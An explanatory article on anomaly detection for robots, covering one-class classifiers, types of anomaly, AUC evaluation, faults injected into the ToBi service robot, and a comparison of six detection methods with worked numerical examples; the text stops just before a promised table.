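# Anomaly detection on robot sensor data: one-class methods, types of anomaly and the shortage of labelled failures

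## How a robot's faults can be flagged from normal data alone

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit the usual pattern. On a robot, a detection program monitors forces, positions, motor currents and other signals, and raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern. Many of these programs are one-class classifiers, which learn only from normal data, meaning recordings of operation that somebody has judged to be free of failure.

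An ordinary classifier learns from examples of two or more classes and must put every new item into one of them. In an example from TU Delft's web page *One-class Classification*, a classifier for apples and pears labels an object of another kind a pear. A one-class classifier learns a description of a single class and rejects anything that does not match it.

*Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of one-class classification to a 1975 paper by Minter, who called it "single-class classification". The present name is traced to a 1989 conference paper by Hush on training neural networks with one class. Methods based on support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the training data, were the leading approach in the 2000s, and methods based on deep neural networks followed in 2017.

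### What a robot records, and why labelled failures are scarce

Even a single arm produces a lot of data. In *Model-free robot anomaly detection*, Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues worked in 2014 with a lightweight arm from KUKA and the German Aerospace Center. Each reading had 63 numbers, including the commands to the arm, the torques in its joints and motors, currents, temperatures and the load it carried. Adding rates of change brought the total to 176. Each reading had to be judged within one millisecond to keep up with the arm's control loop.

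Thoduka, Gall and Plöger published recordings of a robot placing books on a shelf, with images from its head camera and readings from a force sensor in its wrist. *A Data Set for Fault Detection Research on Component-Based Robotic Systems*, by Wienke, Meyer zu Borgsen and Wrede, contains the messages that a service robot's programs sent to one another, along with counters for things like processor load and network traffic.

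The simplest way to monitor a robot is to set a fixed limit on each signal, and many robots do this. Hornung and colleagues object that separate limits ignore how the signals depend on one another. The torque a joint needs varies with the arm's position, so a limit loose enough to avoid constant false alarms misses many faults. Another method compares the robot with a simulation of it, but this detects only faults that disturb a simulated relationship. If the simulation covers only positions, a slipping gear can go unnoticed for a long time, because the controller drives the motor harder and the arm still reaches the right position.

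Training an ordinary classifier to recognise failures requires labelled recordings of them, which are hard to get. Sometimes failures are rare. But Wienke and colleagues point out that people who work with research robots often see misbehaviour and still have little usable data from it, because either too few runs were recorded or the recordings don't note which fault occurred and when. Labelling takes experts' time. Provoking failures damages hardware, can endanger people, and may not give the right data, since, as Hornung and colleagues remark, smashing a part does not reproduce the effects of wear.

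Possible failures are also endless, so no collection of errors is certain to include the ones nobody foresaw. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* makes this argument for training on normal data.

According to *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), however, developers can often readily collect failure data while they train a robot, and could use them to improve detection. This seems right for a learned controller that fails at its task many times during training, but much less plausible for a gearbox that wears out after three years.

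### From normal runs to an alarm

Engineers first record the robot doing its task and keep the runs, or complete executions of the task, that went well. Hornung and colleagues moved each joint of their arm from one limit to the other and back, pausing for five seconds at the ends, to cover as much of the normal range as they could. Normal behaviour missing from the recording may later set off an alarm. According to *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), two of the field's basic difficulties are that capturing every kind of normal behaviour is very hard and that normal behaviour keeps changing in many settings.

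Next, the engineers cut the stream into windows, short stretches of consecutive readings that the detector scores as one item. One second of a 63-signal stream, sampled 100 times a second, makes a window of 6,300 numbers. A longer window covers more of the movement, but a brief knock then makes up a smaller part of it and the alarm may come later. Hornung and colleagues scored each instant separately, though they thought windows might improve their results a good deal.

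Training then produces a rule that gives any window an anomaly score, a number that is higher for less normal windows. Some methods produce a likelihood instead, which is higher for more normal windows, and flipping its sign gives an anomaly score. The score can be based on distance from known data. Hornung and colleagues built a first map that covers the normal readings with overlapping bell-shaped bumps. A training reading outside the existing bumps gets a new bump, about as wide as the sensor noise, while a reading inside an existing bump shifts that bump's centre and adjusts its width. A later reading too far from every bump counts as unknown.

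Their second map instead fills the empty regions with spheres. The program picks a random point, discards it if it is too close to normal data, and otherwise grows a sphere around it until the sphere almost touches the nearest normal reading. Both maps needed too much computation to make a decision every millisecond, so the team used them to train a fast two-class classifier, with the second map taking the place of the failure data that nobody had recorded.

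A model can also score anomalies by compressing the data. For example, the current a controller requests normally matches the current the motor draws, so the normal pairs might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A model that has to store each pair as one number will store its position along the line through these points, and can rebuild all three exactly. Given the pair (3, 1), the same model returns (2, 2). The distance between these two pairs, √2 or about 1.4, is the reconstruction error, which serves as the anomaly score. Separate limits on the two signals would miss this pair, because neither 3 nor 1 is unusual by itself.

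However, this method can miss abnormal readings. The pair (10, 10) is far outside anything in the recording, but it lies on the line, so its reconstruction error is zero. To address this problem, Hornung and colleagues ran a compression step alongside the classifier built from their maps and raised an alarm if either flagged a reading.

The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. Engineers can choose this threshold without any failure data by scoring normal data that they kept out of training. If ten of 1,000 such windows score above the threshold, about 1 percent of similar windows will set off a false alarm in use, which at one window a second is 36 an hour. Hornung and colleagues withheld a random 30 percent of their recordings, and their two maps flagged 0 and 0.1 percent of it. This is a lenient check because readings taken moments apart are nearly identical, so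 many of the withheld readings will have near-copies in the training data. Withholding whole runs is a stricter test and closer to the conditions the detector will meet in use.

Some developers use more than normal data to set the threshold. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot compares its camera images with images from normal execution, but the threshold comes from an extra set of images labelled as normal or anomalous. Hayashi and colleagues similarly complain that, in image recognition, the nine best methods on a "one-class" version of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, all drew on other classes, either through imported outliers or through a network already trained on many categories. For someone monitoring a robot, whether a method is called "one-class" matters less than how many abnormal examples it needed before it worked and whether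 a new robot would have any.

After an alarm, the robot can stop, slow down, try another movement or call a person. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, stress that the consequences of a robot's failure can worsen rapidly, so the monitoring has to leave time for a person or the robot itself to step in. The usual emergency stop often doesn't leave enough time. Hornung and colleagues observe that it is too late once an arm has hit its end stop or exceeded its maximum torque. A robot reaching for a door handle has gentler options, such as changing course before a collision if someone blocks its view. Somebody should also find out what caused the alarm. If the cause was harmless, the new data should be added to the normal set so that the next version of the detector can learn from them.

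### Fault, failure and anomaly

Wienke and colleagues take their vocabulary from the roboticist Gerald Steinbauer. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. Its cause is a fault, which first produces an error, the part of the system's state that can lead to the failure. For example, if the speech recogniser of a robot waiter never frees the memory it uses for sound, that bug is the fault, the shrinking free memory is the error, and the failure comes when the robot can no longer take an order.

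An anomaly is any departure from the normal pattern in the data, whether or not a fault caused it, but usage varies. Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions*, found that some researchers use "anomaly" for a fault that nobody has seen before and others for a symptom of any fault. Nandakumar and colleagues include disturbances from the surroundings, such as an unexpected obstacle, where nothing in the robot is broken.

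An anomaly can be harmless. For example, when a robot with a learned motion planner meets something new, it may take a path it has never taken before but still reach its goal in about the usual time. The data are then abnormal even though the robot has no fault.

The experiment by Hornung and colleagues shows how much such cases can matter. The team could not damage a real arm just to test a detector. They changed its speed, its load or its controller instead, and in one recording hit it gently by hand. These are the percentages of readings that each part of their system flagged:

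| Condition | Map of normal data | Map of empty regions | Classifier built from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld normal data | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Faster movement | 19.8 | 15.1 | 0.001 |
| Slower movement | 16.5 | 27.1 | 0.01 |
| Different controller | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Different load | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gentle collisions | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The collision figures are low because a collision is over quickly; the first map and the combined classifier caught every one. The speed results are harder to interpret. The 19.8 percent figure counts as detection if a faster arm stands in for a fault, but as false alarms if an engineer has merely turned up the speed. Hornung and colleagues in effect took both views. In a further test, they trained the full system, including compression, at 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, ran the arm at 0.6, and counted the absence of alarms as a success. The correct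 view depends on what the operator wants from the arm, so a detector cannot determine it.

The opposite case, a fault with normal-looking data, is more dangerous. Robot controllers correct for small disturbances, so an early fault may not affect the robot's work, and its only trace may be in a signal that nobody recorded. Slow wear is also hard to catch for detectors that keep relearning what is normal from recent data. Hornung and colleagues object that, with one such method from 2011, the wear enters the training data gradually and never differs enough from recent readings to cause an alarm.

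In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), detectors that used signals such as force and torque reliably caught severe failures in a polishing task but missed subtle ones.

### Two ways to group anomalies

Chandola and colleagues group anomalies by how much surrounding data one needs to recognise them. A point anomaly is abnormal by itself, such as a spike in joint torque when somebody knocks the robot's arm.

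A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal under other circumstances. For example, a temperature of 35 degrees Fahrenheit is ordinary in winter but strange in summer. On a robot, the torque that holds up an outstretched arm would be strange with the arm folded. The joint angles are the context, so a detector that receives the torque without the angles cannot distinguish the two cases.

In a collective anomaly, each item may be normal on its own, but the combination is abnormal. For example, Wienke and colleagues built a planning bug into their service robot that sent the arm through unnecessary movements on its way to an object, though every posture was valid. A detector that scores each posture separately cannot find such a fault, which is a major reason to score windows of consecutive readings instead. Chandola and colleagues noted in 2009 that most research dealt with simple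 anomalies, while the ones that mattered in most applications were complex.

Nandakumar and colleagues group anomalies by the kind of data in which they appear:

- A spatial anomaly shows in a single observation, with no regard to time. Their examples include a car or a blanket that a surveillance drone photographs among soil and bushes.
- A temporal anomaly shows in how a signal develops, as when an extra payload alters the pattern of a motor's current.
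- A spatiotemporal anomaly needs both. For a robot that feeds people, the examples include aggressive eating and a covered face, which the detector has to find in a mixture of images, joint torques and sound.

This second grouping, into spatial and temporal anomalies, depends on the sensor at least as much as on the event. Nandakumar and colleagues class an overloaded arm as a temporal anomaly, although its cause is spatial, because the study in question detected it through changes in current, voltage and temperature over time. If a camera had detected the overload, it might have been classed as spatial. The two groupings also overlap, so an abnormal motor current is temporal and may also be a point, contextual or collective anomaly.

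### True positives, false alarms and the AUC

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of abnormal items it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal items it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a detector that catches more failures usually raises more false alarms too.

Suppose a detector gives four normal runs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three faulty runs the scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

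| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 0 of 4 (0) |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 1 of 4 (0.25) |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 (1) | 2 of 4 (0.5) |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 (1) | 4 of 4 (1) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the AUC, which some papers write as AUROC. The AUC equals the chance that a random abnormal item scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every abnormal item scores higher than every normal one, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

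In the example, three faulty runs and four normal runs make 12 pairs. The faulty runs at 0.8 and 0.9 each score higher than all four normal runs, which gives eight pairs in the right order. The faulty run at 0.3 scores higher than only the normal runs at 0.1 and 0.2, which gives two more. Ten of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. The area under the curve is the same, because the curve's height is 2/3 over the first half of the false-alarm axis and 1 over the second half, and 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83.

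The AUC doesn't set a threshold or show how many false alarms and missed faults a given threshold would produce. Suppose a second detector scores the normal runs 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the faulty runs 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. It also puts ten of the 12 pairs in the right order, so its AUC is also 0.83. But an operator who will accept no false alarms catches two of the three faulty runs with the first detector and only one with the second. An operator who must catch all three gets two false alarms with the first detector and one with the second. Which detector is better therefore depends on how serious a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, which the AUC doesn't take into account.

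Even when training uses no failures, calculating an AUC requires correctly labelled examples of both normal operation and failure. Thoduka and colleagues therefore divided their book-placing recordings into 48 successful trials for training, six more for validation, and a test set of 60 anomalous trials and seven successful ones. Scored trial by trial, that test set gives 420 pairs of one anomalous and one successful trial. But every pair includes one of the same seven successful trials, so a single false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points.

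## Software faults injected into a service robot

Experimenters can get reliably labelled failures by injecting faults into a running system. They switch each fault on and off themselves, so they know to the second when it began and ended. Software faults are convenient to inject because an engineer can make a program misbehave for a minute and then restore it without damaging a motor or a gearbox.

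Wienke and colleagues built their data set this way in 2016, using ToBi, a robot that Bielefeld University had entered in the RoboCup@Home competition for service robots since 2009. ToBi has a wheeled base, two laser scanners, three cameras and an arm with five joints. Two onboard laptops run its software as separate programs, called components. One finds people's legs in the laser scans, another recognises speech, another controls the arm, and a central one, called the state machine, selects the next step of the task. The components exchange messages over shared channels, which makes it easy to record the whole system at once.

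ToBi waited on tables. An operator led it around a room and taught it where the drinks and tables were. It then watched for guests who waved, asked each for a name and an order, and fetched the drinks. With two or three guests, this took about 11 minutes.

### Eleven faults and where they came from

The team injected only performance bugs, which make a program slow or wasteful without crashing it. Developers easily miss such bugs in short tests. The doctoral thesis *Framework-level resource awareness in robotics and intelligent systems* describes consequences ranging from wasted energy to a collision that the robot's obstacle avoidance was too slow to prevent.

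To choose realistic faults, the team surveyed robotics researchers in January 2015 and received 61 completed answers. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports that respondents estimated, on average, that 24 percent of bugs affected resources such as memory and processor time. The most frequent cause of performance bugs was a poor choice of algorithm, followed by resource leaks and unnecessary computation. Many respondents said their robots ran for only minutes or a few hours between failures, yet they rarely used automatic fault detection. Respondents gave impressions from memory, and 86 percent of them were university researchers or doctoral students, so Wienke and Wrede don't extend the results to industrial robots.

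The 11 faults cover the seven most frequent causes in the survey, with algorithms and logic merged because the team found them hard to tell apart:

| Cause | Injected fault |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and logic | An error in converting between two notations for rotation, which puts people in the wrong place |
| Algorithms and logic | Unnecessary arm movements on the way to an object |
| Resource leak | The state machine never closes unused network connections |
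| Resource leak | The speech recogniser never frees its sound memory |
| Wasted computation | The person tracker converts the same coordinates several times |
| Wasted computation | The face detector's main loop runs without its usual speed limit |
| Wasted computation | The leg detector repeats its operations |
| Configuration | The state machine has a wrong address for the speech output, and waits for a timeout before it uses the right one |
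| Configuration | The clock of one laptop shifts |
| Threading (how a program divides its work into parallel strands) | The object recogniser delivers its results five seconds late |
| Communication | A participant constantly joins and leaves the message system, which delays messages everywhere |

None of these is a crash, although crashes were the most common problem when respondents described a typical failure in their own words. This is partly because of how the team scheduled the faults.

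### Switching faults on and off

In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers injected one fault per run and left it on until the end. Collecting ten examples of each of 11 faults that way would have taken 110 runs, or about 21 hours of serving drinks. Wienke and colleagues saved a lot of time by injecting several faults in each run, one after another. Each fault had to be reversible, so that the system returned to normal afterwards, because a fault that crashed the system would have ruined the rest of the run.

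They also argue that catastrophic faults are less interesting to detect, because a crash is obvious, while a robot with a milder fault may still be able to repair itself as it works. This is fair for crashes, but it leaves out lasting damage that is neither obvious nor reversible, such as a worn part.

After a random delay of up to 30 seconds, a scheduling program divided each run into slices of 160 seconds, with pauses of 20 seconds between them. In each slice it picked one of the 11 faults at random and switched it on for 80 seconds, starting at a random time that let the fault finish within the slice. If the first slice began 12 seconds into the run, its fault could start at any point from 12 to 92 seconds, and the next slice would begin at 192.

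An expert developer of the system chose the 80-second length, which was long enough for that person to recognise every fault from displays of the messages and resource use, but short enough that the leaks did not crash the system. The 20-second pause was the longest the team expected any recovery to take. Random timing prevented an accidental link between the faults and the robot's activity, which could easily have arisen if an operator had triggered them at convenient moments.

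The finished dataset has 10 runs without faults and 33 with them. It lasts 8 hours and 16 minutes in total and contains at least ten complete examples of each fault. The recordings include an average of 113 messages a second. They also include counters of each component's processor time, memory, threads, open files, and disk and network traffic, most of them recorded once a second. The commands that switched the faults on and off travelled through the same message system, so the labels use the same clock as the data.

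Even with exact timing, data labelled abnormal may still be normal. Wienke and colleagues note that the arm fault is detectable only while the arm is in use. If the scheduler switched the fault on while ToBi was taking an order, no detector could find it until the arm was used. This lowers the best score any method can reach on the data set.

Other researchers have since used the recordings. *Detecting Software Anomalies in Robots by Means of One-class Classifiers* (Quintián, Jove and colleagues, 2025) compares six detectors. *A Hybrid Machine Learning System to Impute and Classify a Component-Based Robot* (Basurto, Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) uses the data on the leg detector and its fault, and counts 1,125 abnormal samples out of 21,892, or about 5 percent. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 95 percent of the time on these data, so accuracy alone is a poor measure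 of a detector here.

### Predicting resource use from messages

High processor load is a contextual anomaly when the messages a component has received don't explain it. A face detector should be working hard if it has just received many images, but the same load would be suspicious if none had arrived. Wienke and Wrede built their 2016 detector on this idea in *Autonomous Fault Detection for Performance Bugs in Component-Based Robotic Systems*. The detector predicts from a component's messages how much of each resource the component should be using, and compares the prediction with the counters.

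The program first reduces each message to three numbers: the size of its content, the number of earlier messages it lists as causes, and the number of extra notes attached to it. Every second, for each channel, it averages these numbers over the last 2.5 seconds and the last 6 seconds, and counts the messages in each period. It also includes the three numbers for the latest message, in case the channel has been quiet for longer. That makes 11 numbers per channel, so a component with ten channels has 110. The program uses outgoing messages as well as incoming ones because they give some indication of what the component is doing internally.

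Wienke and Wrede then randomly divided all the seconds from the ten fault-free runs into three parts. They trained an elastic net on the first part to predict all of a component's counters together. An elastic net is a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small and sets many of them to zero, which helps when many inputs overlap.

Some counters are harder to predict than others, so a large error in one may mean less than a small error in another. On the second part of the data, the program therefore calculates the covariance matrix of the errors, Σ. This is a table that contains the usual spread of each counter's error and how the errors of each pair of counters vary together. If *e* is the list of differences between the measured and predicted counters, the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

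d = √(*e*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *e*)

With a single counter, this distance is the error divided by its usual spread. With two or more, it also depends on how their errors are correlated. Suppose the errors for processor time and network traffic each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that when one is too high the other usually is too. If both counters are 2 above their predictions, the distance is 2.1. If processor time is 2 above and network traffic 2 below, the distance is 6.3. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the second combination gets a higher score because the two errors usually go in the same direction.

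Wienke and Wrede used the third part of the data to set the threshold at the distance that only 0.5 percent of these normal seconds exceeded. They repeated the training for every component, so an alarm also shows where to look for the fault. The method needs only a few successful runs and no expert model of the robot.

### How much the detector found

For comparison, Wienke and Wrede trained a standard one-class support vector machine on the message numbers and the counters together, and set it to flag the same 0.5 percent of its training data. They also tested a program that guessed at random each second.

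| Detector | AUC | Faults flagged at least once | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from messages | 0.650 | 44.6% | 1.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.626 | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 100% | 50.3% |

The two trained detectors have similar AUCs, and neither is good. They differ much more at the thresholds used, where the prediction method flagged almost twice as many faults as the other, with about a fifth as many false alarms.

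Its false-alarm rate was still double the intended 0.5 percent, or about 40 flagged seconds an hour for each component. One likely reason is that Wienke and Wrede divided the normal data by single seconds rather than whole runs, which made their check on the threshold as lenient as the one Hornung and colleagues used. Some of the false alarms may also have been reactions to real faults elsewhere. If one component starts sending messages at a strange rate, healthy components that receive them may also behave unusually.

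The 44.6 percent should also be read with caution, because a fault counted as found if even one of the 80 seconds was flagged. The random guesser scored 100 percent by this measure. If false alarms occurred independently each second at a rate of 1.1 percent, 59 percent of all 80-second stretches would contain at least one. The actual figure is lower, so the alarms must have come in clusters or mostly from certain components. Still, some of the faults counted as found may have coincided with an unrelated alarm.

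Wienke and Wrede preferred the F0.1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged seconds that belong to a fault) with the share of faulty seconds that the detector flags. It gives far more weight to precision because operators soon ignore a detector that often raises false alarms. The prediction method scored 0.521, the support vector machine 0.185 and random guessing 0.133. These scores and the false-alarm rates imply that about 55 percent of the seconds flagged by the prediction method were faulty, so its alarms were worth investigating. They also imply that it flagged only about 9 percent of the faulty seconds, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that the robot was working properly.

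### Why leaks stood out and wrong calculations did not

Wienke and Wrede also calculated the AUC for each fault separately and found large differences. It was high for the leaks and most cases of wasted computation. These faults change a counter directly without changing the messages. For example, a leg detector that repeats its operations receives the same laser scans and sends the same results, but uses more processor time than expected from the messages. Basurto and colleagues point out, however, that the new method did not improve on the support vector machine for the leg detector.

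Detection was much worse for faults that altered the content of messages, because the program records a message's size but not its contents. If the rotation error places a guest on the wrong side of the room, the wrong coordinates take up as many bytes as the right ones, and the calculation takes about as long. Neither the prediction nor the counters change much, so the distance between them stays small.

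Timing faults were also hard to find when they affected rare messages. The state machine, for example, sends messages to the speech output only when ToBi has to talk. A delay in one such message barely changes the averages, and a waiting program uses hardly any resources. The exception was the fault in the message system, which delayed messages throughout the robot. The detector did well on components that send frequent messages at a regular rate, because a gap changes the message counts. Components that seldom communicate often had no message to delay.

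The method therefore detects unexplained resource use, which is narrower than detecting software faults. Wienke and Wrede suggest running it alongside methods that check rules about the messages. They expect it to work best on robots with many small components that exchange a lot of data. It is less suited to a large program that reads camera images directly, because those images never pass through the message system and so cannot be used to predict the load.

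Faults are also harder to locate when components share a processor. If one component takes all the processor time, the others slow down and their detectors may raise alarms too. Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Performance Regression Testing and Runtime Verification of Components in Robotics Systems*, did not solve this problem, but they made the training easier. Instead of using complete runs of the robot, they sent artificial messages to a single component at various rates and trained a model of its resource use on the results. They tried this on a stand-in for ToBi's person tracker. The typical error in predicted processor use was 15.5 percent of one processor core with the best artificial tests, and 13.1 percent with training on real recordings. A developer who changes one component could then retrain its model without running the whole robot again. The experiment measured only the quality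 of the predictions, so it remains unclear how many faults such a model would detect.

### A loose screw

During the recording sessions, ToBi also developed an unplanned fault. A screw inside the gripper came loose, and the sensors no longer detected whether the gripper was holding anything. ToBi often failed to continue its task after closing the gripper on a drink.

Wienke and colleagues published 66 runs and kept the 23 with unexpected behaviour apart from the core data. They blame the screw for the high number. They marked the affected passages by hand and offered them as an additional fault type.

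The screw differed from the 11 injected faults in almost every way that matters for detection: it was a hardware fault, it lasted longer than 80 seconds, it stopped the robot's work, and somebody had to search the recordings to find where it occurred. Respondents to the team's own survey had rated hardware among the most frequent causes of robot failures in general. Wienke and Wrede tested their detector only on the core data, so they report no result for the screw. A message reporting an empty gripper is probably the same size as one reporting a full gripper, so the detector might have detected only the unusual lack of activity after the task stalled.

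Injected faults are good for comparing detectors because every method can be tested on the same faults with the same exact labels. They also show what kinds of trace a method can detect, as the leaks and the rotation error do here. They are much less reliable for estimating how many failures a detector would catch in service. The scheduler gave each of the 11 faults an equal chance, but real faults are not equally common. The same detector would have scored better overall on a set with more leaks and fewer wrong calculations. The faults also had to be plain enough for an expert to recognise within 80 seconds, whereas a real memory leak can take hours to matter and may grow too little in any 80 seconds to notice.

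Using real bugs avoids some of this artificiality. In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) collected 221 bugs that developers had introduced into seven robot software systems, and recreated the defective version of each program. These bugs are closer to what goes wrong in practice than faults written for an experiment, but the collection does not cover mechanical faults such as a loose screw.

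## Six one-class classifiers compared on the same robot

Quintián and colleagues tested six one-class classifiers on a public collection of labelled software anomalies from a component-based robot. This description fits the ToBi recordings. The six classifiers were principal component analysis (PCA), an autoencoder, k-means, k-nearest neighbours, support vector data description (SVDD) and an approximate convex hull. The team ran each with several data preparation methods and settings, and judged them mainly by AUC. PCA performed best in most scenarios, but the best method varied with the type of anomaly.

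PCA usually beat a neural network in this comparison, even though it is more than a century old and takes only a few lines of linear algebra. The results depend a lot on what each method measures. *Detección de anomalías basadas en sensores virtuales y en técnicas one-class*, a lecture by one of Quintián's co-authors (Jove Pérez, 2024), divides one-class methods into those that estimate how densely normal data fill each region, those that rebuild the data, and those that draw a boundary. PCA and the autoencoder rebuild the data, while the other four methods draw boundaries.

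### Putting the signals on one scale

All six methods rely on distances, and distances depend on units. For example, a component's processor use might vary between 20 and 60 percent and its memory use between 500 and 900 megabytes. If the robot records memory in bytes, a change of one megabyte is a difference of a million, while the full range of processor use is a difference of only 40. Processor use then has almost no effect on a distance calculated from the raw numbers.

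Two common remedies are scaling from 0 to 1, which subtracts a signal's minimum and divides by its range, and the z-score, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. They can give quite different results when the training data contain a spike. If a counter stays between 10 and 20 but once jumps to 1,000, scaling from 0 to 1 squeezes its ordinary range into about 1 percent of the scale. The z-score is less affected because the spike is only one of many readings that determine the standard deviation.

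It is hard to predict whether z-scores or scaling from 0 to 1 will work better. Jove Pérez describes a laboratory plant that controls liquid level, where an autoencoder did best with z-scores and a support vector machine did best with scaling from 0 to 1. On an industrial mixing plant, the best autoencoder used the raw data.

### Rebuilding the data

PCA finds the directions in which normal data vary most. It calculates the mean μ of the training data and their covariance matrix, and keeps the *k* directions with the greatest variance as the columns of a matrix *W*. To score a new item *x*, it keeps only the item's position along those directions, rebuilds the item from that, and measures what is missing:

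x̂ = μ + *WW*ᵀ(*x* − μ), score = ‖*x* − x̂‖

In a small example, five normal points lie on a diagonal line from (1, 1) to (5, 5) in whole steps, with their mean at (3, 3). As in the earlier example with motor currents, PCA with one component reconstructs the normal points exactly, flags a point off the line and misses a distant point on it. It reconstructs (4, 2) as (3, 3), which gives a score of 1.41, but (9, 9) scores 0 because it lies on the line.

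The main setting in PCA is the number of components. If it equals the number of signals, PCA reconstructs the data perfectly and every anomaly score is zero. If it is too low, ordinary variation ends up in the residual and hides the faults.

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder *f*, which compresses the data, and a decoder *g*, which rebuilds them. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of ‖*xᵢ* − *g*(*f*(*xᵢ*))‖² over the normal data. The score of a new item is its reconstruction error. If both parts are linear, the best the network can do is learn the same flat surface as PCA. With nonlinear layers on both sides of the compressed form, it can also learn a curved surface.

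The difference matters when signals have a curved relationship. Suppose the normal points are (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), where the second signal is the square of the first. These points vary most in the vertical direction, so PCA with one component keeps only the height. It gives the normal point (2, 4) a score of 2 and the abnormal point (0, 4) a score of 0, although the abnormal point should score higher. An autoencoder that had learned the curve would rebuild (2, 4) almost exactly. It would rebuild (0, 4) as a point on the curve, with an error of at least about 1.9.

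However, an autoencoder has many more weights to fit, and its training doesn't determine how it handles data far from the normal set. It may rebuild (9, 9) badly, as an engineer would want, or fairly well.

### Drawing a boundary around the data

The k-means method summarises the normal data by a chosen number of centres. It assigns each training point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance

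*e* = Σₖ Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖*x* − *cₖ*‖²

where *cₖ* is the centre of cluster *k*. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centre. Michelena, López and colleagues (2023), in *A Fault-Detection System Approach for the Optimization of Warship Equipment Replacement Parts*, a study of Spanish frigates, flag a point if it is farther from its nearest centre than every training point in that cluster.

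With one centre, at (3, 3), k-means makes the opposite mistake to PCA. It flags (9, 9), which is 8.49 from the centre, but accepts (4, 2), which is 1.41 away and so closer than the normal point (5, 5), at 2.83. The number of centres can matter as much as the choice of method, since a second centre is enough to catch both anomalies. One possible result puts the centres at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), with every normal point within 1.41 of its centre. The point (4, 2) is then 2 away from the nearest centre and (9, 9) is 7.07 away.

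The k-nearest-neighbours method keeps all the training data and commonly scores a new item by its distance to the *k*-th closest training item, or by its average distance to the closest *k*. With *k* = 1, (9, 9) scores 5.66, its distance from (5, 5), and (4, 2) scores 1.41, its distance from (3, 3). The normal points are also 1.41 apart, so (4, 2) is no more isolated than they are, and the method does not flag it. If the recording had normal points at every tenth of a step, they would be only 0.14 apart and (4, 2) would stand out.

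Nearest-neighbour methods therefore need plenty of normal data. Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik (2025), in *Tighten The Lasso*, point out that distance-based methods also become slow on large data sets and do poorly where data density is uneven. Robot data are often uneven, since a robot may spend minutes waiting and only a second closing its gripper.

SVDD looks for the smallest sphere that holds nearly all the normal data. It chooses a centre *c*, a radius *R* and an allowance ξᵢ for each of the *N* training items to solve

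minimise *R*² + *C* Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(*xᵢ*) − *c*‖² ≤ *R*² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*.

The score of a new item is its distance from the centre, ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖, and the item is abnormal if its score exceeds *R*. The allowances let some training items lie outside the sphere, and *C* sets the size of the penalty for this. If the normal data included a faulty reading of (20, 20), a sphere that had to contain everything would stretch from (1, 1) to (20, 20), and (9, 9) would be well inside. A lower *C* reduces the penalty for leaving the faulty reading out.

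The function φ transforms the data before SVDD fits the sphere. Without a transformation, the smallest circle around the five normal points has its centre at (3, 3) and a radius of 2.83, so SVDD flags the same points as k-means with one centre. Users normally choose a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity as a value that falls quickly with distance. The sphere in the transformed space then corresponds to a boundary that can bend around the original data. With the similarity exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), SVDD flags both (4, 2) and (9, 9). A much wider kernel makes the boundary more like a circle. A much narrower one makes it wrap tightly around each training point, so SVDD flags new normal data too. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD draws the same kind of boundary as a one-class support vector machine, the type of detector that Wienke and Wrede used as their baseline.

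A convex hull is the shape that a rubber band takes when it snaps around a set of nails. For a training set of *n* points it consists of every weighted average of them:

CH = { Σᵢ αᵢ*xᵢ* : αᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ αᵢ = 1 }

Any point outside the hull of the normal points is abnormal. The hull of the five normal points is the line between (1, 1) and (5, 5), so both test points fall outside it.

Calculating a hull for many signals is slow. Itai and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of readings raised to the power of half the number of signals. For 10,000 readings of ten signals, that is about 10²⁰ steps. The approximate version therefore projects the data onto many random planes and computes a flat hull in each, which is quick. It flags a new reading that falls outside the hull in at least one plane. A reading inside the full hull is also inside every flat one, so the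 approximation adds no false alarms. It can miss an abnormal reading that falls inside the flat hull in every chosen plane, but using more planes reduces that risk. An expansion factor λ can enlarge or shrink the hulls, and Jove Pérez tried values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1.

### Why the best method depends on the anomaly

The table lists the example's scores. The threshold is the highest score among the normal points. For nearest neighbours, a normal point's score is its distance to another normal point. For the hull, the score is how far a point lies outside it.

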